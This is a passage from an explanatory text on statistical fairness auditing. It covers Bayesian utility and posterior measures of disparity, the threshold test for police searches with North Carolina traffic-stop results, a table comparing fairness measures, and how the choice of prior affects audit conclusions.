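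$$u = \sqrt{(1-\delta)^2+v^2}-\sqrt{\delta^2+v^2}.$$

The utility is −0.63 for the first company and −0.41 for the second. I find these numbers hard to use, and at a disparity of 0.5 the utility is always zero, regardless of the amount of evidence. A posterior probability distinguishes the two companies more directly. With flat priors, the probability that yellow applicants have the better chance is 99% at the first company and 83% at the second.

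Their COMPAS test shows another difficulty. They compared four models by the difference between the most and least favoured racial groups. For every model, those groups were Asian and Native American defendants, who numbered six and four among more than 1,400 people in the test data. Logistic regression came first because it predicted no rearrest for two of the four Native Americans, while the other models did so for none. The ranking therefore depended on ten people, whose groups were compared because they had the most extreme rates.

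Rewarding uncertainty also creates a bad incentive. Duong and Conrad point out that an employer could appear less discriminatory by rejecting applicants from a very small group, because that group's treatment is always uncertain. They suggest merging small minorities into one larger group, which prevents this but can hide differences between the minorities.

### Inferring the threshold behind a decision

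The methods so far estimate a gap that an auditor could compute directly with enough data. The threshold test estimates how much risk a decision maker requires before acting against members of each group, which nobody records. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) developed it for police searches in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. An officer who stops a driver judges the probability that the car contains contraband, such as drugs or weapons, and searches if that probability exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold for black drivers means that officers search them on weaker evidence. Corbett-Davies and Goel defend equal thresholds, rather than balance, as the standard of equal treatment.

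The records show only how often police search each group and how often they find something, and these rates don't determine the threshold. In an example by Simoiu and colleagues, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers can produce these rates, in which case police discriminate against red drivers. But if the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, thresholds of 30% and 25% can produce the same rates, and police then discriminate against blue drivers.

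The test gets around this by comparing many police departments. It describes the risks of each race in each department by a beta distribution, so each pair of race and department has three unknowns (the mean, the spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates. Four races and 100 departments give 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues then assume that, on a suitable scale, the mean and the spread are each the sum of a race effect and a department effect, which leaves 606 unknowns. Priors shared between departments stabilize the estimates where police stopped few drivers of some race.

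They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Inferred threshold | 95% posterior interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% | 14–16% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% | 3–10% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% | 5–8% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% | 11–16% |

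Searches of black drivers were nearly as successful as those of white drivers, yet the inferred threshold for black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, searches of black drivers succeeded more often, 16% of the time against 13% for white drivers. Success rates alone would suggest discrimination against white drivers there. The thresholds inferred from the test were instead 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, because the distribution of risk among black drivers seemed to have a longer upper tail. Simoiu and colleagues find this longer tail plausible, since searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common per stop for black drivers as for white drivers.

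The fitted model reproduced the observed search rates to within about 0.1 percentage points and the success rates to within about 3 percentage points. The main results didn't change with broader priors or with thresholds that varied randomly from stop to stop. Neither check can confirm the assumption about race and department effects, on which the results depend heavily. If officers stop black drivers for different reasons in different cities, the effect of race on risk may vary by city, and this variation could appear in the model as a difference in thresholds.

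*Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) introduced a variant of the threshold test that runs more than a hundred times faster. *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests* (2020) used the method to examine whether Black patients had to be at higher risk of infection than white patients to get a test. But the method is hard for outsiders to check. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) argues that many practitioners don't use it because understanding and running it takes considerable statistical knowledge.

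### The measures side by side

The table compares the main measures for a yes-or-no outcome.

| Measure | Compares groups among | What its probabilities describe | Data needed | With little data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | People with the same outcome | How often a rule flags people | Decisions, outcomes, groups | Noisy, above all for rare outcomes |
| Calibration | People with the same score | How often the outcome follows a score | Scores, outcomes, groups | Very noisy at rare scores |
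| Balance | People with the same outcome | Each person's estimated risk, averaged | Scores, outcomes, groups | Noisy, limited by the smallest cell |
| Bayesian balance | People with the same outcome, under each possible model | Belief about which model is true | Features, outcomes, groups and a prior | Favours rules that rely less on features |
| Posterior for a gap | Whichever people the chosen gap compares | Belief about the size of the gap | The data for that gap and a prior | Stays close to the prior |

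An auditor can compute a posterior for a balance gap, a calibration gap or a gap in error rates, so using Bayesian statistics doesn't determine which gap matters for fairness. It also doesn't reduce the conflict between balance and calibration. If base rates differ between groups and a calibrated score is imperfect, more data will make the auditor more certain that at least one balance gap isn't zero.

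With little data, Bayesian balance and the posterior for a gap can shift a fairness judgment in opposite directions. Dimitrakakis and colleagues count uncertainty about a small group against a rule. In the audit with the gap of 0.08, however, the small group and a prior centred on zero together make the score look fairer than the raw gap suggests.

### The dependence on the prior

The main objection to the Bayesian approach is that two auditors with the same data can reach different conclusions if they choose different priors. In that audit, the probability of a gap above 0.05 ranged from 2% to 74%, depending on the width of the prior. A company could choose a narrow prior and announce that its score is almost certainly within the limit.

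The usual reply is that the prior matters less as the data grow. Suppose the smaller group had 200 people in the class instead of 20, with the same observed gap of 0.08. The probability of a gap above 0.05 would then be 90% with a prior standard deviation of 0.05 and 96% with a flat prior. When the answers differ widely, as they do with 20 people, the disagreement shows that the data can't settle the question. An auditor should therefore report results for several priors. A regulator could also fix the prior in advance, so that companies can't adjust it after seeing their results.

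The centre of the prior needs as much attention as its width. For a calibrated score, zero is often not a reasonable expectation. If base rates differ by 10 percentage points and the score explains 15% of the outcome variance in both groups, both balance gaps will be 0.085. Centring the prior at 0.085 instead of zero, with the same standard deviation of 0.05, raises the probability of a gap above 0.05 from 42% to 83%. An auditor who knows the base rates and the score's accuracy has no good reason to ignore them when choosing the prior.

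The reply works less well for assumptions about the form of a model. Data on more traffic stops would not show whether the threshold test separates the effects of race and department correctly. The calibration curves of Ji and colleagues became more overconfident as data accumulated. Frequentist methods that rely on a model share this weakness, so it is not a reason to avoid priors. But an auditor should try models with different structures as well as different priors.
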